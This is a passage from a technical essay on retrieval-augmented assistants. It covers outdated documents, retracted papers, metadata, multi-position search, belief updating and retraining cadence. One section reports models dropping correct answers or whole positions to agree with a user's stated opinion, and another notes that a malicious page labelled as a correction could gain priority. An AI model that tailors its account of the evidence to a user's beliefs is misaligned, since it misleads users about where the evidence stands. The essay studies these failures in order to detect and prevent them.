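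At the second step, the model may use search terms that come from the old view. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that search agents (models that search repeatedly) often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. Without search, models still correctly answered up to 44.5% of the questions in existing benchmarks in at least one of four attempts.

A query written to confirm a guess tends to return support for it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that such a query resembles the abstracts of supporting studies more than those of studies that found no effect, which may use different terms. Authors also tend to leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Its early literature is large and positive, but a 2016 replication by many laboratories found little support. An assistant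 that searches for "ways to counter ego depletion" may see only the early papers. Chauhan assumes that retrieval favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4, but this figure is a guess based on studies of publishing rather than tests of a search system.

The user can also introduce the old view. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents given a wrong hypothesis by the user with agents given none, using invented topics and a fixed set of documents. In one example, the two agents gave different answers even though both had opened the evidence against the hypothesis.

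At the third step, similarity scores barely reflect a document's age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. It cites a test in which a system that tracked document versions answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. Successive Cochrane reviews with the same title would be just as hard to tell apart.

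The last step seems to cause the most trouble. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on questions about facts that change quickly. When a model got one wrong, they checked whether its search had found the necessary documents. They then ran the model again with only those documents, and once more with the other search results added. If the model succeeded only without the other results, those results had distracted it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in the study, distraction by conflicting evidence was the main cause of failure.

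### One outdated document can be enough

*Stale-Document Poisoning* measures how much damage a single old document does. The researchers collected 317 documented reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each, they recorded the old answer, the new answer and an official source for both. One medical example is the once-standard advice to routinely give beta blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally.

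They first tested 12 models on the medical reversals without any documents. All 12 did worse on recent reversals than on 33 others that were settled years before the models were trained. The gap ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 to 36 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

The main test covers only questions that a model answers correctly on its own. If E is the set of these questions, the poisoning rate is

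P = (number of questions in E that the model gets wrong after reading an outdated document) / |E|

On the medical questions, one outdated document under a neutral heading overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. That instruction caused each model to get 19 more questions wrong and no more right.

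Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction and a heading that called the document "most current", Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. On its own, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every field. After reading one outdated document, apparently with the same instruction, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

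The highest rates come from a harsh test. Models were instructed to follow a one-line document that gave only a year and a recommendation, with nothing else to compare it with. The neutral condition is probably closer to ordinary retrieval, but its figures come from two small models.

The harsh test is still relevant because operators do tell assistants to trust retrieved documents over memory. That instruction helps when the documents are current. Given the up-to-date version instead, each of the six open models tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The safety of the instruction therefore depends on how well the collection is kept up to date.

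Asking the model to check each document first may not help much. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was then told to follow the document in its answer, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong, even though it had labelled the document for every one of those questions as superseded.

### The same document at two dates

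In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might be reacting to the content. The researchers removed this difference for 50 reversals. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question. On the first date, the document's advice was still valid. On the second, something had replaced it. A model that takes account of the date should give the old answer the first time and the new one the second time. The measure is

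G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it stops being valid)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions of the test, the prompt also gave the validity boundary, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
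| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched from the old answer to the new one on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions with dates alone, but on at least 47 with a boundary. The small models improved much less.

The weak result for dates is not very surprising. A recommendation from 2012 may still be good advice in 2026, and nothing in the first version of the prompt indicates otherwise. The model can switch only if it has already learned about the reversal and applies that knowledge. When the prompt includes a boundary, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers' analysis of the two large models' internals is consistent with this explanation, because the components that carried the date's effect to the answer were also active when the models compared ordinary dates, or numbers with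 a threshold.

The large models can therefore apply a boundary once somebody has found it. Finding it is often easy in law, because a court's decision has a date. A scientific position rarely ends on a particular day, so the maintainer has to work out the boundary from the reference range and the record of earlier revisions.

### Correct guidance doesn't always displace the old

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models both accept current advice and reject outdated advice. Its benchmark, DriftMedQA (earlier called ConflictMedQA), starts with 195 recommendations from recent guidelines on HIV and diabetes. The researchers wrote an "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit or replacing a drug. A language model turned the pairs into 4,290 patient stories, half with current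 advice and half with outdated advice. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each story.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice. The overall score is the average of the two rates, so a model that endorsed everything would get 0.50. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.65.

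Wu and colleagues made up the outdated versions, so many may never have appeared in any guideline. The benchmark shows whether a model notices that advice differs from the current standard, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model remembers an earlier standard.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was retrieval from a collection that contained only the 195 current recommendations. The search put the right one into the model's input 92% of the time. The second was direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They measured how often a model endorsed two incompatible versions of a recommendation, counting only cases where it endorsed at least one.

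For Llama 3 8B, this conflict rate started at 45%. Retrieval alone raised it to 70%, fine-tuning alone lowered it to 43%, and the two together lowered it to 26%. For Ministral 8B, retrieval alone raised the rate from 34% to 40%, and combining it with fine-tuning lowered it to 10%. Retrieval made both models more likely to endorse current advice but less likely to reject outdated advice. Current and outdated advice often differ by one number or phrase, so a model may treat the current text as support for the outdated advice.

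The combination had the best overall score for all three models that received both remedies. But the researchers fine-tuned each model until it had memorised all 195 pairs, then tested it on new stories about the same pairs. The result shows that a model can apply a revision it has been trained on, but not whether it can handle a new one. Adding a sentence to each current document stating what that document changed would take less work, but the study didn't test this.

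The conflict rate would be a poor measure for open questions. If researchers regard two incompatible answers as reasonable, an assistant should present both, but doing so would count as a contradiction.

### Why newest-first ranking is not enough

Sorting by date looks like a simple fix, and it does help a little. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tests a re-ranker that takes the four closest matches and ranks them by

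score = (c + r)/2 + b/10

Here c is the document's cosine similarity to the query, and r is its year, scaled so that the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The bonus b is 1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the collection had one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows the share of answers that the study counted as poisoned, before and after re-ranking.

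| Field and model | With correct dates | With no dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any field, so it did worse than plain similarity search.

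The formula can also rank a newer paper above a more relevant older one. Suppose a collection runs from 2014 to 2024. A 2014 paper that closely matches the query, with a similarity of 0.80, scores 0.40, while a loosely related 2024 paper with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. Limiting the re-ranker to the four closest matches reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The effect is worse for an open question, because a position whose best evidence dates from 2014 would drop out of the results even though researchers in the field still hold it.

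Dates are also easy to get wrong. Websites often reset a page's date after fixing a typo. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models as re-rankers, with false dates added to the start of 100 passages per query. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each one above it was dated a year earlier, back to 1926. Every model moved newer-looking passages up, and one passage rose 95 places. Passages typically moved only two to five places, even though the dates spanned a century. A language model that re-ranks documents may already favour new ones, in which case a bonus for recency would count the date twice.

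Even correct dates can mislead a model that prefers newer documents. Hu and colleagues found that in two existing benchmarks, nearly all the distracting documents were older than the right one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest. They built a harder benchmark that adds newer pages on a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world. It also includes old claims that unreliable sites have republished with a new date. In science, a model asked about treating children could similarly choose a 2026 guideline for adults over a 2023 guideline for children, and a 2026 commentary could make a refuted result from 2015 look new.

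Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, proves that the order of claims alone cannot always show which claim is current. Suppose a system sees the claims A, then B, then A again. The field may have changed to B and somebody then reposted an old document, or it may have changed to B and then back to A. The right answer is B in the first case and A in the second, so no rule that uses only the order of the claims can be right in both. The system also needs to know whether the second A reports a new change.

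Yadav, whose company sells memory software for AI, tested this on 130 software facts that had each changed once. A system that replaced each old value with the new one answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When the old statements appeared a second time, accuracy fell to 10.8%. A rule against reviving replaced values restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also miss a real return to the old value. This kind of return happens in science too. Many Cochrane verdicts have gone from definite back to inconclusive.

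### Retracted papers in literature tools

Retracted papers are the clearest case of a document that should carry a warning. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to a direct question about whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

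The overviews are the most relevant part for a range of positions, because a user who asks for an overview doesn't know there is a retraction to ask about. Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for 8.

Other tests gave mixed results. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, aarontay tried several tools on one well-publicised retracted paper about mentorship. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, while scite assistant, SciSpace and Undermind summarised the paper without mentioning it. But one famous paper is too small a test. In a test with 21 retracted papers, which the AI Incident Database also describes, ScholarQA referred to 17 without a warning.

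Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models questions such as "Which study concludes that…?" about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47. Using the papers was reasonable, because the model had been asked for those specific studies, but over a third of those answers contained no warning. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

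The model's memory is no substitute for a retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, with no web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Chatbots also screen reading lists poorly. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots failed to pick out the retracted papers reliably from a list of 132 and gave different results when asked again.

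A visible notice seems to work much better. Thelwall's comparison set of ordinary papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models recognised them in eight of nine cases when they had the full text. Nine cases are very few, but the test with 21 papers had a similar result. Consensus at first cited 18 of them without a warning. After the company added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited five.

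Some tools delete retracted papers. This keeps them out of overviews, but the tool has nothing to show a user who asks about one, and the model may rely on its memory of the original claim. It is safer to leave the paper out of ordinary searches and keep a record of the retraction notice for questions about that paper.

### What each document should carry

These results suggest a list of things to record with every document:

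| Field | What to record | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | When this version's content appeared, ignoring cosmetic edits | Treating a reposted old text as new |
| Evidence date | When the data or the literature search ended | Treating a new commentary as new evidence |
| Status | Current, replaced, disputed or retracted, and when somebody last checked | Relying on the model to know |
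| Links between versions | What the document replaces and what has replaced it | Counting two versions as two sources |
| Validity boundary | When, or under what condition, the conclusion stops applying | Expecting the model to work it out from dates |
| Scope | The patients, country or method it covers | Letting a newer but off-topic document win |
| Retraction notice | Its date, its reason and the source of the notice | Citing the paper without a warning |
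| Position | Which entry in the reference range it supports or opposes | Losing a position from the search results |

The model must be able to read the status and the boundary. If they are only in a database column that the search program uses, they can improve the ranking but can't influence how the model interprets the document. A plain sentence or two at the top of the document is enough. For the probiotics review, it could be "Cochrane replaced this 2014 review in 2023. The update rates the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and calls for further large trials."

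That wording marks only the 2014 review's claim of certainty as outdated. Labeling the review "superseded" without explanation might lead the model to drop the view that probiotics work, which is still reasonable. For most scientific documents, the maintainer should say which part of the conclusion no longer holds.

Small models may do better without the old documents. Yadav gave a model with 7 billion parameters either the current value alone or a note that the value "was A; is now B". Accuracy was 95.4% with the current value alone and 84.6% with the note. The large models in *Stale-Document Poisoning* handled explicit boundaries almost perfectly, so the decision to include old documents should depend on a test of the model in use. The model will still need them to answer questions about the history of a topic.

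The maintainer should take a document's status from the publisher or a retraction database, never from its own text. Otherwise, as Yadav notes, an obsolete or malicious page could gain priority if its text labelled it a correction.

### Searching for each position separately

Search can narrow a range even if every document is current and correctly labelled. Suppose a position accounts for a share p of the papers on a question, and the top k results are roughly a random sample of those papers. The chance that none of the results supports the position is

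(1 − p)ᵏ

If ten search results were drawn at random, they would include no paper supporting a given position 35% of the time if it had 10% of the papers, and 60% of the time if it had 5%. Real search rankings probably miss minority positions more often than this, because a general query uses the majority's vocabulary. An assistant that runs a single search and summarises the results will therefore often leave out positions that are in the reference range.

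Letting an agent search for longer doesn't solve this. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that deep research agents find with those that experts cited on the same topics. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the experts' papers. In a later test of newer agents, the best found 25%, mainly by listing more papers, many of which the experts had not cited.

A better method uses the reference range to plan the search:

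1. For each position, write a query in the words its supporters use. For dark energy, the maintainer would search separately for the cosmological constant, time-varying dark energy, modified gravity and quantum gravity.
2. For each position, add a query for evidence against it, with terms such as "failed replication", "no effect" or "retraction".
3. Run one query that names only the question, limited to documents newer than the reference range, to look for positions that aren't on the list yet.
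4. Keep the best two or three documents for each position, and apply preferences for recent documents only within a position. The newest paper for a minority view then competes with older papers for the same view, and can't be crowded out by newer papers for the majority.
5. Give the model the documents grouped by position, together with each position's weight from the reference range.

The weights in step 5 guard against the false balance that could come from giving every position the same number of documents. If a search for a position returns only loosely related papers, the program should report that it found no new evidence, because irrelevant documents can distract the model from relevant ones.

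When a position is missing from an answer, the maintainer can find the cause with a version of Hu and colleagues' test. If no document in the search results supports the position, the queries or the collection need improving. If one does, the maintainer can run the model again with only that document. If the model now reports the position, the other documents were distracting it, and fewer documents or clearer labels may help. If it still leaves the position out, better search won't fix the problem.

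## Checking that the model moves as far as the evidence warrants

A search can put the right paper into a model's input, but the model still has to give that paper the right weight. It can abandon a correct answer because of one outdated document, or hardly change its answer after reading a strong new trial. To detect either mistake, a maintainer needs one number for how far the model's answer moved and another for how far it should have moved.

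### Measuring a change of belief

The weight of evidence is the change in the log-odds of a hypothesis. If a model gives the hypothesis a probability of p₀ before it reads a study and p₁ afterwards, the weight it gave the study is

w = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

When a model moves from a probability of 0.50 to 0.80, the odds rise from 1 to 4, so the weight is w = ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. The same weight would move a model from 0.80 to 0.94, a change of only 14 percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, the weight a study deserves is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, which doesn't depend on the starting probability. This makes log-odds a better scale than probability.

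In the earlier example, the drug trial's result was nearly six times as probable if the drug had no effect as if it lowered the death rate by 4 points. That result deserves a weight of about 1.78 in favour of "no effect", which should raise a model's probability of "no effect" from 0.50 to 0.86. A model that stops at 0.60 has weighted the result at only 0.41 and under-updated, while one that goes to 0.97 has weighted it at 3.48 and over-updated.

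A model can also change its probability for the wrong reason, for example because the user expressed an opinion or because it counted one trial twice when two documents described it. The new probability may still be right, so a single before-and-after test can't rule out this kind of error.

### Updates that are too large

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to biology. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for the main test. The hypotheses come from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits.

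Each hypothesis predicts the result of one real experiment, such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". The model doesn't see that experiment. It reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The hidden result then shows whether the hypothesis is true. The set of hypotheses is built so that half are true.

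The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities. Two of these state a probability in text, and the third, a classifier, outputs only a number.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.704 |
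| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones, but their probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5.

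Those probabilities were mostly too low, which may partly reflect how the hypotheses were selected. The researchers balanced the set so that half were true, but a biologist might well expect most combinations of drug, gene and cell line to show no effect. When the prompt told the models to start from 0.5, their probabilities became somewhat more accurate, but the models got worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

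Igoe and colleagues grouped the updates by size to judge them separately from the starting probabilities. They compared how often hypotheses with similar starting probabilities turned out to be true after large updates and after updates close to zero. The slope β is the change in the actual log-odds for each unit of weight the model gave the evidence. It is 1 if updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large.

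Every model had a slope below 1, ranging from 0.13 for Qwen3 answering at once to 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that answers at once. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41. When a model with that slope moves from 0.50 to 0.80, the outcomes justify a move to about 0.64. At a slope of 0.13, they justify a move to only 0.54.

Some of this overreaction is noise. When a model generates its probability as text, the figure varies slightly each time, and this random variation looks like unjustified updating. The classifier always gives the same figure for the same input, so noise can't explain its slope.

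The slope (β) also leaves out every case in which the stated probability stayed the same. These cases made up 68% of the updates for the version of Ibis0 with the best slope. Many of those results may have deserved no weight, but the slope would look just as good if the model had ignored important ones. A maintainer who uses the slope should therefore also report the share of studies that left the probability unchanged.

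On average, all the models raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones. They were worse at judging how relevant each result was. In the drug data, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, and all except Ibis0 gave too much weight to broad genome-wide summaries, which bear only indirectly on the gene in question.

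Igoe and colleagues also reordered the evidence without changing its content. The classifier gave extra weight to whatever came first, but this changed the odds by only about 26%. It made larger errors when combining evidence. If a supporting and a contrary result are independent, their joint weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. When answering at once, Qwen3 missed that sum by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. The classifier missed it by a factor of 2.6, and both text versions of Ibis0 came within a factor of 1.3.

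This kind of training may not carry over to a new field. When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the biological domains and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Its calibration may have held only because all three domains had the same proportion of true hypotheses.

### Updates that are too small

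Forecasting research suggests the opposite. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested models on 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a later news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. Each model gave one probability as of the day the question opened and another as of the news item's date, with the item included in its input.

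The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's over the same period. They did not use the final outcome because a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance can be right to do so even if it happens. Anyone maintaining a range of reasonable positions on an open scientific question would also have to use the crowd's forecast in some form, since the outcome may be decades away.

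Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but not nearly far enough. The claim about direction looks generous, because the best of six small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, and random guessing would match 33%. The models did better when the prompt simply asked which way the news should move the forecast, with one model's agreement with the crowd rising from 34% to 49%.

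The method also partly explains the finding that models move too little. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a move from 60% to 65%, yet any movement by the crowd counted as a change. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one item.

Showing the models the whole series of news items removed that last disadvantage, but agreement on direction still fell, from 35% to 32% for one of the two larger models and from 34% to 30% for the other. When asked directly about direction, the first model also answered "up" more often in cases where the crowd had not moved, 278 times instead of 221. Extra documents seem to have pushed its answers towards "up" whatever they contained.

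Yuan and colleagues also put the crowd's forecast into the prompt, but this brought no measurable improvement. That is discouraging for maintainers who hope a model will adopt the weights in a reference range once it can read them. Current assistants are far more capable than the models they tested and may do better.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model could overreact to one kind of document and underreact to another. EDB-Bio gives models experimental results with effect sizes and significance levels, and scores the models against outcomes. The forecasting study gives them short news snippets and scores them against a crowd. A correction such as halving every update would be unsafe unless the maintainer has measured the same model on the same kind of document.

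### Misjudging the quality of studies

A model may give a study the wrong weight because it can't tell a good study from a poor one. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. A model receives the studies that the reviewers used, in full or as abstracts, and answers whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. The other possible answers are "insufficient data", for when the studies don't allow an analysis, and "uncertain effect", for when the reviewers could analyse them but couldn't reach a conclusion.

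The best of 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 matched them on 32.4%, so the studies clearly affected its answers. Three clinicians with about ten minutes per question averaged 72%, but each answered only 20 questions.

The models sometimes updated too little and sometimes too much. One question compared CPR by untrained bystanders with and without pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials had found a significant difference in survival, but the reviewers' pooled result favoured continuous compressions. Given three similar results, the model answered "no difference". It had updated too little, because trials that are inconclusive individually can be conclusive when pooled.

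Another question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous immune reaction. One of two studies found a significantly higher risk, and the model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases and the people who diagnosed them knew each patient's treatment.

Models most often missed the answer "uncertain effect". The better models tended to confuse it with "no difference". A model that reads weak studies as proof of no effect will wrongly narrow the range of reasonable positions.

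Accuracy rose with the certainty that reviewers assigned to the evidence and with the share of studies that individually supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the studies supported it and 41% when none did. But Polzak and colleagues measured that support by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When a question has only one study, this is almost the same as measuring whether the model gets the question right, so the 51-point gap is probably inflated.

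A longer prompt asked the models to assess quality by identifying each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. Their accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Shuffling the studies lowered the scores of five models by 1 to 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

### When the user's opinion changes the range

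*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models cover fewer positions when they have information about what the user believes. Its method, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. It splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that mean the same thing. A model must then list a set number of different opinions on the thread's question, and a second model checks which groups the list covers.

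When the prompt stated the user's belief, most of the views that models left out were ones that opposed it. Mundada and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions had received more votes in the thread. It was right 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% after a prompt that stated a belief. The user's opinion therefore affected both which views were included and how much support each was judged to have, although it added no new evidence.

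The second model's checks are approximate. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it agreed with them 80% of the time, and when it disagreed it was usually too lenient. The reference contains only the views of Reddit users, and the questions are mostly matters of opinion. But something similar happens with facts. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, describes models that state a fact correctly when asked neutrally but disavow it once a user expresses the opposite belief.

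When an assistant changes its answer to agree with users, the change can look like a response to evidence in a log of conversations. Suppose a large trial casts doubt on a treatment. Researchers who have read it start telling the assistant that they no longer think the treatment works, and ask for the current views. The assistant leaves out the favourable position in order to agree with them. An auditor who compares answers from before and after the trial would see the range narrow within weeks in the direction the trial supports, and might credit the retrieval system with the change. But a user who still believed in the treatment would get the old answer.

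A careless test can confuse the effect of evidence with the effect of the user's opinion. The prompt "This new trial found no benefit, so I've changed my mind" includes both a trial result and an opinion, so the tester can't tell which one changed the model's answer. The tester can separate the two effects by also pairing the same trial with the opposite opinion.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) distinguishes adapting to a user's feelings, through tone and empathy, from adopting the user's beliefs. An assistant can explain a failed replication more gently to someone who has worked on the theory for ten years, but it should give that person the same positions with the same weights as everyone else.

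### A test protocol

The following test varies study quality, order, repetition and the user's view separately. Only better studies and independent repeats should move the range.

1. Pick a question with at least two positions in the reference range and write short reports of invented studies about it, so that the model can't recall the real results. Keep the reports out of any collection that an assistant searches.
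2. Before running the test, have specialists estimate the ratio of likelihoods for each result, as they would for a real study. Its logarithm is the weight the study deserves.
3. Ask the model for the probability of each position, first without any studies and then with them. Use a new conversation each time, and run each version at least 20 times.
4. Average the log-odds rather than the probabilities. Replace answers of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, as Igoe and colleagues did, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.
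5. Ask an ordinary open question as well, and record which positions the reply includes. A model may give a sensible probability for a position and still leave it out of its answers.
6. Change one factor at a time, as in the table.

| Factor | Versions to compare | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A large blinded trial, or a small unblinded one that reports the same effect | The better trial moves the model further |
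| Order | The same studies in the opposite order | Nothing |
| Repeats | A second independent trial, or a press report about the first | The new trial adds its own weight, and the press report adds none |
| User's view | No opinion, an opinion in favour, or one against | Nothing, apart from tone |

Here are invented results for a model that starts at 0.50 on position B. The specialists gave a strong trial a weight of 1.39 and a weak one 0.41.

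| Input | Probability of B | Weight given | Weight deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trial | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Weak trial | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Strong trial, then a weak trial against B | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| The same two trials in the opposite order | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Two independent strong trials | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Strong trial and a press report about it | 0.89 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
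| Strong trial, user favours B | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| Strong trial, user opposes B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.39 |

A tester who tried only the strong trial would have passed this model. The other rows show that the model barely distinguishes a strong trial from a weak one and gives a press report almost as much extra weight as a second trial. The user's opinion shifts the model's log-odds by 1.33 between the last two rows, nearly as much as the trial itself does. Order makes little difference, and the gap of 0.08 could easily be noise, which the tester can check by comparing it with the variation between runs of an identical prompt.

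The user in this test has to state an opinion without support, because the model may be right to move if the prompt also gives reasons or mentions unpublished results. The opinion is worth testing with both the strong and the weak trial, since it may have more influence when the evidence is weak. The tester should also have the user repeat the opinion over several turns, because a model may hold its position at first and concede later.

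Invented studies show how a model weighs evidence when it can recall little about the topic. On real questions, its existing knowledge may interfere, so a few real cases should follow. Preferably, these should include some in which a review moved from a definite verdict to an uncertain one, because models have great difficulty giving "uncertain" as an answer.

The maintainer can fix some failures without retraining the model. If repeated reports of the same trial sway the model, the search program can merge them before the model reads them. If the model responds too little to the quality of the evidence, the maintainer can add the reviewers' grade of certainty to each document, but would have to rerun the test to see whether the model uses it. If the user's view sways the model, the maintainer can use one call to draft the list of positions from the neutral question alone and a second to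 adapt the explanation to the user without changing the list.

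## Choosing how often to retrain, and on what

Better documents and instructions can't fix every outdated answer. A model that answers from memory won't read a new review, and one that bases its search queries on an old view may never find it. To update what the model remembers, its developer has to train it on newer text. How old that knowledge gets depends on how often the developer retrains it and how long each new model takes to come out.

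### How the schedule sets the age of a model's knowledge

Let g be the gap between a model's training cutoff and its release, and T the interval between releases that bring newer text. On release day, the model's knowledge is g months old. It gets a month older every month until the next such release, by which time it has reached g + T. For users who always switch to the newest model and use it evenly over time,

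average age = g + T/2

If g and T are both 5 months, the age runs from 5 to 10 months and averages 7.5. If both are 3 months, it runs from 3 to 6 and averages 4.5.

The same formula gives the average lag between a change in a field and the release of a model that reflects it. A change at a random moment comes between 0 and T months before the next cutoff, and the release follows g months after that. This lag is a best case, because it assumes that plenty of text describes the change at once and that the model learns it.

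Shortening g by a month lowers the average by a month, twice as much as shortening T by a month. If both start at 5 months, cutting g to 3 would lower the average to 5.5 months, while cutting T to 3 would lower it only to 6.5. But the gap g includes the tuning and safety testing that follow pretraining, so shortening it carries risks.

Irregular releases raise the average age. When intervals vary, T/2 becomes the mean of T² divided by twice the mean of T. Intervals of 2 and 8 months have a mean of 5, but users spend four fifths of their time in the longer one, so the average age is g + 3.4 months, compared with g + 2.5 for regular 5-month intervals.

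### What developers publish

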